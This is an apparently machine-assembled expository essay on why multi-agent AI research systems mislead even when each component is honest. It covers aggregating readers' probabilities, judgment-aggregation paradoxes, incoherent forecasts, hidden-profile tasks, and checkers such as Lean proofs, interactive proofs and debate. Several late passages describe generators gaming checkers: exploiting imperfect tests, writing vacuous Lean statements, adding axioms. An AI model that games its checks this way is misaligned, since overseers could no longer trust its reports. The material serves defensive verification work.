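Signing helps much less with research. A signed record could prove that an agent connected to the site with the review naming Orison Fabrication, but the review would still be false. Signatures can confirm whether an event took place inside the system, but most of what a research assistant tells its users is about the world outside it.

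### What it would cost to check everything

In Ghosh's test, checking the signatures on a message took about a thousandth of a second, and no language model had to read the evidence. A message with one claim and its evidence was typically between 4.2 and 6.1 kilobytes, roughly 7 to 13 times its size without them. The sender had to wait about a second for the signer to add the record to a signed version of the log.

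Checking claims against their source documents requires a lead agent to read far more than its subagents' replies. Suppose a research answer contains 40 claims, each from a different 10,000-token document, and each reader subagent replies in 100 tokens. The lead agent reads 4,000 tokens of replies, but it would have to read 400,000 tokens, a hundred times as much, to check every claim against its full document. Opening only the relevant passages would take fewer tokens, but a passage might omit an important qualification.

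When a component checks a claim, its result is another report. The checker may be wrong or may not have looked, so the lead agent should attribute "I checked the claim and it is correct" to the checker, just as it should attribute "the tests passed" to the agent that reported it. The chain of reports has to end with a component that examines what the claim describes, or with a record that no agent could have written.

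A developer therefore has to choose what to check. If q is the probability that a claim is false, L the loss from relying on it, and c the cost of a check that would reveal the error, the check is worthwhile when

q × L > c

In the earlier example, a report of success on an ordinary fault had a 12 percent chance of being wrong. If a false report would give the hospital's staff eight hours of extra work, the expected loss is about 56 minutes, so rerunning tests that take five minutes is worthwhile. It would stop being worthwhile only if the chance of a false report fell to about one percent. If a wrong dose could reach a patient, rerunning the tests would be worthwhile even if a false report were far less likely.

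The lead agent could reasonably skip checking a claim about the colour of a button. It can still add a sentence saying that the coding agent reports the change and that nobody has confirmed it, so the user can decide whether to look.

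## How combining several honest reports can produce a false picture

Even when a lead agent has good evidence for each claim on its own, it can go wrong in putting the claims together. Suppose several readers report to it side by side, and each is sincere about what it found and how sure it is. Suppose also that each reader is calibrated, which means that its probabilities match how often it is right. Of all the claims to which a calibrated reader gives a probability of 80 percent, 80 percent are true, and the same holds for every other probability x that it uses:

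P(the claim is true | the reader's probability is x) = x

A reader that sincerely assigns 95 percent probability to claims that are true half the time is honest but badly calibrated. Even good calibration doesn't make a reader informative. If half the claims in a set are true, a reader that assigns 50 percent to every one is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help distinguish the true claims from the false ones.

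### Twenty claims held at 95 percent

Suppose the readers send the lead agent 20 claims about tarvolin, each with a probability of 95 percent, and their errors are independent. The lead agent puts all 20 into its answer as plain statements. The chance that they are all true is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

If an answer combines 20 claims that each have a 95 percent chance of being true, on average one of them is false. For the whole answer to have a 95 percent chance of being free of errors, each claim would need about a 99.7 percent chance of being true, assuming the errors are independent.

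Each statement passes the best-guess test of Friedl and colleagues. But the lead agent would fail the same test if it added "everything in this answer is correct", since that claim is more likely to be false than true. Although the agent doesn't say this, a user who reads 20 unqualified statements in a row may well assume it.

*The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) describes the same situation in books. An author believes each statement in her new book. Readers found mistakes in her earlier books, so she also believes that this one contains some, and she says so in the preface. Each of these beliefs is rational, yet they can't all be true. Makinson suggested that the puzzle comes from confusing the claim that each belief is rational with the claim that the whole set is rational. The example supports only the first claim.

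Henry Kyburg had reached a similar result in 1961, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* recounts. In a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, someone who accepts anything with a probability of at least 99 percent will accept, for every ticket, that it will lose, and will also accept that one ticket will win. Kyburg responded by rejecting the principle that anyone who rationally believes each of two claims can rationally believe both together. A lead agent that pastes its readers' claims into one answer relies on that principle.

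As with the qualifications in a chain of summaries, the figure depends on the errors being independent. The probability that all 20 claims are true would be 95 percent if they rested on one trial and were either all true or all false, and zero if no two errors occurred together, because 20 separate risks of 5 percent add up to a certainty that one claim is false. The lead agent can't tell from the individual probabilities alone where in that range the answer lies.

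How much this matters depends on what the user does with the answer. A doctor who wants only the usual dose needs one claim, which has a 95 percent chance of being true. If she wants a conclusion that depends on all 20 claims, there is a 36 percent chance that all of them are true. The lead agent can warn her that about one of the 20 claims is probably wrong, as Makinson's author warned readers, but it helps more to tell her which claims the conclusion depends on.

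### Quoting the most confident reader

Several readers may also report on the same claim, and the lead agent then has to combine their probabilities into one. Suppose the claim is that tarvolin causes gout, and that it is as likely to be true as false before anyone reads anything. Five readers each read a different study, and each study independently has an 80 percent chance of reaching the correct conclusion. All five readers are calibrated, so each gives the claim a probability of 80 percent if its study points to gout and 20 percent if it doesn't.

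The lead agent quotes the reader that is most confident of the claim. It will therefore report 80 percent whenever at least one study points to gout. If tarvolin does cause gout, this is almost certain to happen, with probability 1 − 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.9997. If it doesn't, this still happens with probability 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.672. The claim was equally likely to be true or false at the start, so

P(the claim is true | at least one reader gives 80%) = 0.9997 / (0.9997 + 0.672) ≈ 0.60

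When the lead agent reports 80 percent confidence, it is right only about 60 percent of the time, even though it is accurately quoting a calibrated reader. The reader's 80 percent was correct for someone who had seen only that reader's study, but not for the lead agent, which had five replies and picked this one because it was high.

To combine the replies properly, the lead agent should multiply the odds by four for each reader that gives 80 percent and divide by four for each that gives 20 percent. If k of the five readers give 80 percent, the odds in favour of the claim are 4²ᵏ⁻⁵ to 1.

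| Readers giving 80% | Most confident reader | Average of all five | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 80% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 80% | 68% | 98.5% |
| 3 | 80% | 56% | 80% |
| 2 | 80% | 44% | 20% |
| 1 | 80% | 32% | 1.5% |
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 0.1% |

In the worst case, a single reader gives 80 percent, and the user hears that gout is likely, although the five studies together make it very unlikely.

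The lead agent is sometimes right to quote the most confident reader. If the other four studies don't mention gout, their readers will reply 50 percent, and the correct combined figure is the 80 percent reported by the one reader that found evidence. But the lead agent has to look at the other replies to know this.

The table shows that averaging can make the combined forecast underconfident. When four readers out of five give 80 percent, the average is 68 percent, yet the claim is almost certainly true. *Combining probability forecasts* (Ranjan and Gneiting, 2010) proves that any weighted average of two or more different calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated, unless all the weight is on one of them. It recommends correcting the average with a fitted curve. However, *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, reports that averaging can improve calibration when the individual forecasts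 are overconfident. A developer whose readers overstate their confidence may therefore do quite well with a plain average.

### Counting one source twice

The correct probabilities in the table assume that the five readers have independent evidence. Suppose instead that two readers each find a news article saying that tarvolin causes gout, and both articles describe the same trial, which has an 80 percent chance of being right. Both readers correctly reply 80 percent. If the lead agent treats the replies as independent, it will multiply the odds by four twice, get 16 to 1, and report 94 percent. The correct figure is 80 percent, because the second article adds no new evidence. With five such articles, the lead agent would report 99.9 percent.

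So five replies of 80 percent can justify a conclusion of 99.9 percent or one of 80 percent, and the five numbers alone aren't enough to determine which. The missing information is where each number came from, as it is when doubt disappears at a single handoff. A provenance record that named the trial behind each article would let the lead agent count the trial once.

Such a record wouldn't show every shared cause of error. For example, if all the readers are copies of one model, they may misread different documents in the same way. Anthropic found that its agents made strikingly similar choices. When it started 30 of them on building a game at the same time, 18 gave a code branch the same name.

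Shared evidence also weakens the usual argument for letting a majority decide. In the 18th century, Nicolas de Condorcet showed that if voters judge independently and are each right more than half the time, the probability that the majority is right rises toward certainty as the group grows. A majority of five independent readers, each right 80 percent of the time, is right 94 percent of the time. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) points out that this guarantee fails for language models whose errors are not independent.

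Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, show how much of Condorcet's result still holds when everyone shares evidence that may mislead them all at once. Larger groups still do at least as well as smaller ones on questions their members tend to judge well, but their accuracy generally levels off short of certainty. In the gout example, adding readers cannot raise accuracy above 80 percent if they all depend on the one trial.

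### A majority that contradicts itself

A lead agent might avoid probabilities altogether and ask its readers for a yes or a no. Suppose everyone agrees that tarvolin is dangerous for patients with kidney disease if and only if it builds up in their blood and the resulting level disturbs the heart. Three readers with different documents answer as follows:

| | Does it build up? | Would that level disturb the heart? | Is it dangerous? |
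|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reader B | Yes | No | No |
| Reader C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reader's answers are consistent, but the majority answers contradict each other, because a majority accepts each of the two conditions for danger and a majority also judges the drug not to be dangerous. If the lead agent reports all three majority answers, a careful user will notice the contradiction. If it reports only that two of the three readers judged the drug not to be dangerous, its statement is true, but the user has no way to notice the contradiction.

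List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had noticed it earlier in courts, where most judges may find that a contract was valid and most may find that the defendant's conduct would breach it, yet most find him not liable. List and Pettit also describe a more extreme case than the one in the table, in which three workers decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. One majority agrees that the danger is serious, a different majority that the device would work, and another that they can bear the loss, yet all three vote against buying it.

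Majority voting is not the only rule with this problem. List and Pettit consider any rule that turns the judgments of two or more members into a judgment for the group, where the issues include at least two separate claims, their conjunction and its negation. They prove that no such rule can satisfy all three of these conditions and always give the group a complete and consistent set of judgments that includes everything that follows from it:

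- Universal domain: the rule works for any combination of judgments, as long as each member's own are complete, consistent and include whatever follows from them.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which member holds which judgments.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a claim depends only on the members' judgments on that claim, and in the same way for every claim.

Systematicity is the easiest requirement for a designer to give up. The lead agent can take a vote on the two conditions and work out the conclusion itself, which here is that tarvolin is dangerous. This overrules two of the three readers, but those two deny the danger for different reasons, and a majority rejects each reason. The drawback is that the answer may depend on which claims the designer treats as premises, and List and Pettit observe that one person's premise may be another's conclusion. In medical research the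 choice is often easy, because documents report on clearance and heart rhythm, and somebody has to infer the danger from those findings.

Anonymity is also easier to drop in an AI system than in a committee. Software components don't have the claim to an equal say that people usually have, so the designer can give more weight to a reader with better documents. Letting that reader decide everything would avoid contradictions but would ignore what the other readers found.

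The group could also leave some questions open. If there are k claims to decide, counting each claim and its negation as one, the group can guarantee consistency by accepting only claims that more than (k − 1)/k of its members support. For the three claims in the table, that is more than two thirds, so all three readers would have to agree. They don't all agree on any of the claims, so the group would accept nothing. List and Pettit think such a rule would leave most groups unable to act. A research assistant is in a better position because it can tell the user that its readers disagree about both the build-up and the heart, and let her decide what to do.

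The same difficulty affects estimates of quantities. Dietrich and List imagine three experts who each estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output, where the total must equal the product of the other two. Each expert's figures are consistent, but the middle estimates are not. The middle estimates of €106,000 per worker and 26 million workers imply a total of €2,756 billion, while the middle estimate of the total is €2,900 billion. Averages can be inconsistent too. Dietrich and List prove a more general impossibility theorem, with six conditions, that covers such cases. They consider two of the conditions most open to challenge, one of which requires the group to settle each quantity separately. They too suggest settling the basic quantities first and calculating the rest from them.

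### Probabilities that cannot all be right

To save money, a system may send each question to only one component. There are then no votes to count, but the answers to related questions can still conflict. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) gives the example of a system forecasting which kind of company will have the largest stock market launch by an American AI startup in 2026. The system asks one specialist model about infrastructure companies, another about model developers, a third about application makers and a fourth about everything else. Each model gives a probability that looks reasonable for its own category, but the four probabilities add up to 2.50. They should add up to 1, because exactly one category must win.

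Probabilities are coherent if a single assignment of probabilities to all the possible outcomes would produce them. The four forecasts are incoherent, so someone who treated them as fair prices for bets that pay $1 each would pay $2.50 for all four and collect $1, losing $1.50 whichever category won.

Kotawala measures incoherence by the distance from the system's probabilities p₁, …, pₘ to the nearest coherent set r₁, …, rₘ:

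ε = the smallest possible value of √[(p₁ − r₁)² + … + (pₘ − rₘ)²]

In the example, the four probabilities add up to 2.50, which is 1.50 more than they should. The nearest coherent set usually comes from subtracting the same amount from each, here 0.375, which gives a distance of about 0.75.

Kotawala also proves that, if each answer comes from a single component, coherent components guarantee a coherent system if and only if no logical constraint connects one component's questions to another's. If one component forecasts rainfall and another an unrelated election, any coherent forecasts from the two will fit together. But if one forecasts a Republican win and another a Democratic win in the same two-party race, each can give a probability of 60 percent without contradicting itself, and the system's probabilities will add up to 120 percent.

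The experiment used 469 groups of related questions, each with four random assignments of questions to models, for a total of 1,876 cases. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4-nano and Llama 3.3 70B. Kotawala adjusted each model's probabilities to be coherent across the whole group before combining the models' answers, so any incoherence in the result came from mixing models.

| Questions in the group | What coherence requires | Incoherent groups |
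|---|---|---|
| Several outcomes, exactly one of which will happen | The probabilities add up to 1 | 94% |
| A claim and its negation | The probabilities add up to 1 | 66% |
| A, B, and "A or B" | "A or B" is at least as probable as either, and no more probable than their sum | 43% |
| A, B, and "A and B" | "A and B" is no more probable than either, and not too improbable if both are likely | 33% |

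These shares make the problem look bigger than it usually is because they include tiny discrepancies. Among 1,770 cases with known outcomes, half had a distance of 0.004 or less, and repairing them made no measurable difference to accuracy. Nearly all the harm came from the other half, mostly from the quarter of cases with distances above 0.154. Most of the study simulated a system by assigning questions at random. When a planning model chose the specialists for 20 groups and wrote their instructions, the average distance was about half as large, but all 20 groups were still incoherent.

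Stronger models made smaller errors but did not eliminate them. With Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, the average distance fell from 0.118 to 0.072, but 97.8 percent of the groups with exactly one true outcome were still incoherent.

Replacing the system's probabilities with the nearest coherent set removes the incoherence completely and takes about a thousandth of a second. Kotawala compared this repair with three looser methods on groups with exactly one true outcome. Letting the specialists search the web slightly increased the average distance from coherence. Showing each specialist the full list of outcomes helped, but 53 percent of groups still had distances above 0.05. Having another language model combine the answers reduced that to 15 percent. The comparison gave the repair an advantage, because only it received the constraints in exact form. A research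 assistant that writes in ordinary prose would first have to work out which of its claims constrain one another, a problem Kotawala leaves open.

Coherent probabilities can still be badly wrong. Suppose the Republican in the two-party race has a 90 percent chance of winning. The repair changes the system's two forecasts from 60 percent each to 50 percent each, which brings them slightly closer to the truth and reduces the sum of squared errors from 0.34 to 0.32. Kotawala proves that the repair can never move the forecasts further from the true probabilities if those satisfy the constraints. But the user is now told that the race is even, when the Republican is the strong favorite.

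The repair can make an answer more misleading. Readers can see that something is wrong when two forecasts add up to 1.2, but a pair of 50 percent forecasts hides the disagreement from them. Kotawala advises developers to report the distance along with the usual measures of calibration.

### When no agent has all the facts

In all these cases, the lead agent receives the relevant information and combines it badly. Groups can also fail because their members never pool the decisive facts. Psychologists study this with "hidden profile" tasks, in which the facts everyone knows favour a wrong choice and the facts that only one member knows favour the right one.

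*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) gives an example in which four agents choose where to send people in an emergency. All four know the options: a town with well-supplied hotels across a bridge, a town with shelter and volunteers beyond a tunnel, and a hilltop school that is usable but lacks privacy. Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't: the river is just below the bridge, a dam upstream is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and a massive fire is blocking the truck. Anyone with all four facts would choose the school, but no single fact is decisive, as with the two tarvolin documents about kidneys and heart rhythm.

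In August 2026, Anthropic ran tasks like this with groups of four agents choosing between two options, such as two job candidates. The agents discussed the choice and voted, and Anthropic counted how often the better option won a majority, over 400 runs for each model. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 succeeded about 85 percent of the time, while groups of the other models succeeded between 17 and 36 percent of the time, which is worse than choosing at random. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

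Li and colleagues found a similar gap with 15 older models and 65 tasks. Groups chose correctly 30.1 percent of the time, compared with 80.7 percent for single agents that had all the facts. People have the same weakness. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis that found human groups spend much more time discussing what everybody knows than what only one member knows. The low scores are partly due to the task design, because researchers choose shared facts that favor a wrong answer. The scores show how badly groups can do when the evidence is split this way, but they give little indication of how often that happens.

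This could happen without any agent lying. All the facts were true, and in the tasks of Li and colleagues nobody told the agents that they had different information. An agent that didn't mention the dam might have assumed that the others knew about it, or not seen why it mattered. Agents that voted for the wrong town could have been choosing the town favoured by the facts they had heard. Such a group passes the part-by-part standard but fails the pooled-information standard, because a single agent given all the group's facts usually gets the right answer.

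The agents' main difficulty was sharing what they knew. On 18 tasks, Li and colleagues made every agent disclose everything it knew in its first message. Accuracy rose from 3.7 to 92.6 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3 to 98.2 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only asking agents to share everything worked less well, and GPT-4.1 reached 46.7 percent on three tasks. Longer discussions did not reliably help, and larger groups gained less from discussion. It raised accuracy by about 35 percentage points with three agents and by less than one point with seven, although each of these sizes was tested on only a few tasks.

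In a hidden profile, the decisive fact comes from one agent and contradicts what everyone else believes. The same was true of the false testimony in the turnip stories of Yan and colleagues. An agent that discounts whatever only one witness reports will reject both the lie and the true report from the one colleague who knows about the dam, while an agent that readily believes lone witnesses will accept both. Anthropic concludes that making agents more sceptical in general fixes one failure by worsening the other. It notes that courts are more selective, giving less weight to witnesses who have an interest in the outcome while still protecting a lone witness.

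Experiments with dissent fit this explanation. When Li and colleagues told one agent in four to be adversarial, group accuracy on three tasks rose from 23.3 to 49.2 percent for GPT-4.1 but fell from 88.9 to 30.6 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

A more specific request worked for all three models tested. In each of two rounds, every agent stated one or two relevant facts and gave one reason why the group's current favourite might be wrong. The agents then summed up the strongest evidence and their remaining doubts, and voted. On the 18 tasks, accuracy rose from 3.7 to 80 percent for GPT-4.1, from 17.3 to 72.7 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 4.3 to 74.3 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. This procedure directs the agents' doubts at the favoured answer instead of at one another's reports, which may be why it avoids the problem with general scepticism. Similarly, a lead agent inclined to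 call tarvolin safe could have asked each reader for anything in its document that might count against that, which would have given the reader of the pharmacology paper a reason to mention the kidneys.

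## Whether a checker can make an unreliable generator's answers honest

All these failures can happen when every component is honest, but a developer may also have a component that is often wrong or might lie. The usual remedy is to put a checker between that component, the generator, and the user. The generator proposes answers, and the checker accepts or rejects each one. For the hospital's dosing program, the generator might be a model that writes repairs, and the checker might be a set of tests that determines which repair the hospital gets.

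### How many accepted answers are correct

Suppose the generator writes 1,000 repairs and 300 of them work. The checker accepts 90 percent of the working repairs and 10 percent of the faulty ones, so it accepts 270 that work and 70 that don't. About 79 percent of the accepted repairs work. If only 50 of the 1,000 work, the same checker accepts 45 working repairs and 95 faulty ones, and the figure drops to 32 percent.

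In general, let p be the generator's success rate, t the true-accept rate (the share of correct answers that the checker accepts) and f the false-accept rate (the share of wrong answers that it accepts). Then

P(correct | accepted) = pt / [pt + (1 − p)f]

This is the Bayes' rule calculation from the example of the subagent that reported passing tests, with the checker's verdict in place of the report. It is easier to see what the checker contributes if one writes it in odds:

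odds that an accepted answer is correct = [p / (1 − p)] × [t / f]

If a checker accepts 90 percent of correct answers and 10 percent of wrong ones, its acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by nine. Odds of 3 to 7 become 27 to 7, but odds of 1 to 19 become only 9 to 19. A user therefore learns very little from the claim "our checker is 90 percent accurate" without knowing the generator's success rate. If only 5 percent of the generator's answers are correct, the checker would have to multiply the odds by 361 for 95 percent of accepted answers to be correct. If it still accepted 90 percent of correct answers, it could accept only about one in 400 wrong ones.

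### What more attempts change

A developer whose generator usually fails may let it keep trying until the checker accepts something. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for the result. Suppose the system makes N independent attempts, picks at random among those the checker accepts, and gives no answer if it accepts none. Let s = pt + (1 − p)f, the chance that the checker accepts any one attempt. The system then gives a correct answer with probability

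(pt / s) × [1 − (1 − s)ᴺ]

The bracket on the right is the chance that the checker accepts at least one attempt, which rises towards 1 as N grows. The fraction pt / s is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and it doesn't contain N. With p = 0.05, t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the figures are:

| Attempts | At least one attempt is correct | Checker accepts at least one | System gives a correct answer | Share of accepted answers that are correct |
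|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 14% | 4.5% | 32% |
| 10 | 40% | 78% | 25% | 32% |
| 50 | 92% | 99.9% | 32% | 32% |

After 50 attempts, the generator has almost certainly produced a working repair, but the system still gives the hospital a faulty one two times out of three. The difference is that the system now nearly always answers, whereas before it gave no answer 86 percent of the time.

The share of accepted answers that are correct even falls with more attempts when questions differ in difficulty. Suppose p is 0.3 for half of the questions and 0.05 for the other half. With one attempt per question, most accepted answers are to the easier questions, and about 66 percent of all accepted answers are correct. With unlimited attempts, the system answers every question, and only 56 percent of its answers are correct.

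Iyengar reports a gap between generating a correct answer and selecting it. When a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, made many attempts at each mathematics problem, at least one attempt was correct for 98 percent of the problems, but the most common answer was correct for only about 43 percent.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that when a checker accepts some wrong answers, repeated attempts can raise accuracy only so far. They had models write programs, used a benchmark's ordinary tests as the checker, and ran the accepted programs through a much more thorough set of hidden tests. Accepted programs from weaker models failed the hidden tests more often. In many cases, a weaker model with unlimited attempts would still have been less accurate than a stronger model with a single attempt.

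They also looked at what happens when a wrong answer does damage. If a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one costs c, giving an accepted answer is worthwhile only if

P(correct | accepted) > c / (1 + c)

If 79 percent of answers are correct, the benefits outweigh the harms as long as a wrong answer does less than about 3.9 times as much harm as a correct one does good. At 32 percent, a wrong answer must do less than about half as much harm as a correct one does good, and no hospital would say that of a dosing program. In experiments by Stroebl and colleagues, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer, and for some weak models it was zero.

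A better generator mostly solves the problem, but it can also raise f, the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts. Iyengar found that tests accept a larger share of a capable model's wrong programs, presumably because its mistakes are subtler. If p, the share of the generator's answers that are correct, rises from 0.3 to 0.8 while f doubles to 0.2, 95 percent of accepted answers are correct, so the better generator still improves reliability. A generator that has learned what the checker misses is more worrying. Stroebl and colleagues warn that training a model on an imperfect checker's verdicts can teach it to exploit the checker's weaknesses, which would raise f without raising p.

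### A checker that accepts nothing false

If f is zero, the formula becomes pt / pt, which is 1 for any generator that ever succeeds. Even if a generator were right only once in a thousand attempts, any accepted answer would be correct. With t = 0.9, though, it would need about 3,300 attempts for a 95 percent chance of an accepted answer.

Testing cannot show that f, the rate at which a checker accepts wrong answers, is zero. If a checker rejects all 300 wrong answers in a trial, f could still be as high as about 1 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. If only 5 percent of the generator's answers are right (p = 0.05), an f that high would leave 17 percent of accepted answers wrong. The next generator may also make mistakes that the trial didn't include. To be sure that f is zero, a developer needs a checker whose design rules out false acceptance.

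Proof checkers come closest to making an unreliable generator's answers honest. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a theorem has a statement and a proof, both written as code. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and theorems already proved. This check requires no mathematical insight. The proof can come from a professor, a language model or even a random number generator, with help from other programs, and nobody has to trust any of them because the kernel checks the result.

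A generator could cheat without attacking the kernel, by redefining a symbol so that the theorem means something easier or by adding an axiom that assumes the result. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to trick the user, and it classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. For these it recommends a tool called comparator. Someone trustworthy writes a "challenge" file with the statement of the theorem and a gap where the proof should be, and the generator submits a file with the gap filled. Comparator then checks that the statement and every definition it uses are the same in both files, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it. It can also check the proof with several independently written kernels.

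Even so, f = 0 is an idealization. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) describes a fix for a kernel bug that let a malicious program get any statement accepted.

### A thousand agents and Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof took 129 pages, and reviewers had found a serious gap in an earlier version. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* announced the first complete computer-checked version. Dozens of Claude agents wrote its about 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days.

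*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, November 2026) describes a second run with one lead agent and 999 helpers. The team received 60 statements to prove, including the theorem, along with the definitions they use, 47 lemmas from the earlier work and a one-sentence sketch of the proof. Nobody steered the agents after that. Each agent built and checked its proofs with Lean's tools and submitted them to a shared repository, where a grader checked them again. The team finished in 28.7 hours, with a proof one-seventh as long as the first.

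Nobody could have read the messages of a thousand agents to find out which agents were reliable, and the result didn't depend on anyone doing so. The agents in the first run made mistakes. On the third day, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, one agent pointed out that another's planned argument rested on a false claim about modular functions. Agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, and they caught several false ones this way. Without these checks, they would have wasted days trying to prove false statements, but Lean would not have accepted a proof of one.

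Lean also prevents qualifications from getting lost, as they do in a chain of summaries. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who was leading his own project to formalize the theorem, notes in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that the main argument in Anthropic's first proof works only for prime exponents of 17 or more. Earlier work by other people covers the smaller ones. In Lean, a condition like "for primes of at least 17" is part of the lemma, so an agent that uses the lemma in a later step must prove that its own prime meets the condition, or Lean will report an error.

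So the property of having an accepted proof does compose. If the kernel accepts each lemma and the derivation of the theorem from the lemmas, then the theorem holds, however many agents took part and whatever they believed. Buzzard compiled the September code himself, on a 96-core machine that Anthropic lent him, and ran comparator on it.

### Whether the statement means what the English says

A proof assistant's kernel can check a proof against a formal statement, but it can't check whether that statement means the same thing as the sentence the mathematician had in mind, which is what most users read.

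Some mistakes of this kind show up because they make the statement impossible to prove. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a plausible two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that ranges over Lean's natural numbers. These include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as well-formed, but the kernel will reject any attempted proof.

A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because it is easy to prove. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* uses the example that every prime greater than 2 is odd. A careless or dishonest translator could write that if p is prime and p equals 4, then p is odd. No number meets both conditions, so the statement is vacuously true and trivial to prove. If a generator writes the statements as well as the proofs, rewarding it for accepted proofs encourages it to drift towards statements like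 this one. The generator couldn't do this in the Fermat case, because a human wrote the one-line goal and comparator confirmed that it matched the version in Mathlib, Lean's community library.

In newer mathematics, a short statement may rely on very long definitions. Stating the Hodge conjecture formally takes more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. For the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom Math formalized in October, the relevant definitions run to about 5,600 lines, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He considers the existence of the proof by far the best evidence that the statement is right. The proof is good evidence against slips like the one about zero, which make a statement false, but weaker evidence against a definition that makes the theorem too easy.

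OpenAI's October 2026 release shows how much this matters in practice. It posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, about 45 percent of them with some Lean code. The next day it withdrew three, none of which had Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated one argument and a construction that two other papers relied on.

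Three withdrawals that all come from one slip are weak evidence of the error rate among the other papers without code, especially after a single day. A paper with code can still be wrong, because the code doesn't always cover what the paper claims. Of 290 results that came with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is Corollary 5.4 of the same paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code always covers the main theorem, but a reader who sees "with Lean code" beside the title will probably believe that a computer has checked the famous result.

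The same gap appeared in December, when OpenAI released six papers that disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture is that a space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere must also match it smoothly. Lean accepted a proof that one exception exists, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that the papers claim more than that, including that there are infinitely many exceptions.

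Some doubt that experts will notice such gaps in time. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* offers a bet that within a year, a flawed AI-written proof of a significant result will pass comparator, and that experienced Lean users will need at least 48 hours to find the flaw. The cause would be either a subtly wrong statement or a bug in Lean.

### Questioning a prover that is stronger than the checker

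Lean needs the whole proof written out, and a computer has to read all of it. A weak checker can sometimes do better by asking questions. In an interactive proof, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985, the checker questions a prover that may have unlimited computing power and may lie. The questions depend on random choices that the prover can't predict.

One such method, the sum-check protocol, tests a claim about a total too large for the checker to compute. In a small example, the formula is g(x, y) = 2xy + x + 3, and the total is the sum of its values when x and y are each 0 or 1. That total is 3 + 3 + 4 + 6 = 16, but a lying prover says it is 17.

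1. The checker asks for the total over y as a formula in x. The true answer is 4x + 6. Its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 16, which would expose the lie, so the prover sends 5x + 6, whose values add up to 17.
2. The checker picks a random whole number for x from 0 to 999,999, say 10. The prover's formula gives 56 and the true one gives 46. The two lines cross only at x = 0, so the prover had one chance in a million of getting away with it here.
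3. The prover now has to defend 56. The checker asks for g(10, y) as a formula in y. The true answer is 20y + 13, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 46, so the prover sends 30y + 13, whose values add up to 56.
4. The checker picks a random y, say 7, and works out g(10, 7) for itself. It gets 153, the prover's formula gives 223, and the checker rejects the claim.

Each lie forces the prover into another, until it has to lie about something the checker can calculate. This saves no work with two variables, but with 100 the checker needs only 100 rounds and one calculation with the original formula, instead of adding up about 10³⁰ values. If the formula is a straight line in each variable, as here, a lying prover succeeds with a probability of at most 100 in a million, whatever its strategy. A truthful prover always passes, so even if only 5 percent of the prover's claims are true, 99.8 percent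 of the claims the checker accepts are true.

In 1990, Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs can settle any question that a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the computation would take longer than the age of the universe. But the method needs a claim in exact mathematical form, such as one about the sum of a formula, so it can't be applied directly to a claim like "Tarvolin is safe for patients with kidney disease." It also requires the checker's random choices to stay hidden until the prover has committed to its answers.

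### Letting two models argue

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to extend the idea to ordinary questions. Two models argue for opposite answers, each trying to win, and a weaker judge decides between them. The hope is that a debater can attack the weakest point of a false argument, so that the judge has to rule only on that point. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, a debater that can always tell which half of the remaining steps contains the error can lead the judge to it in ten rounds.

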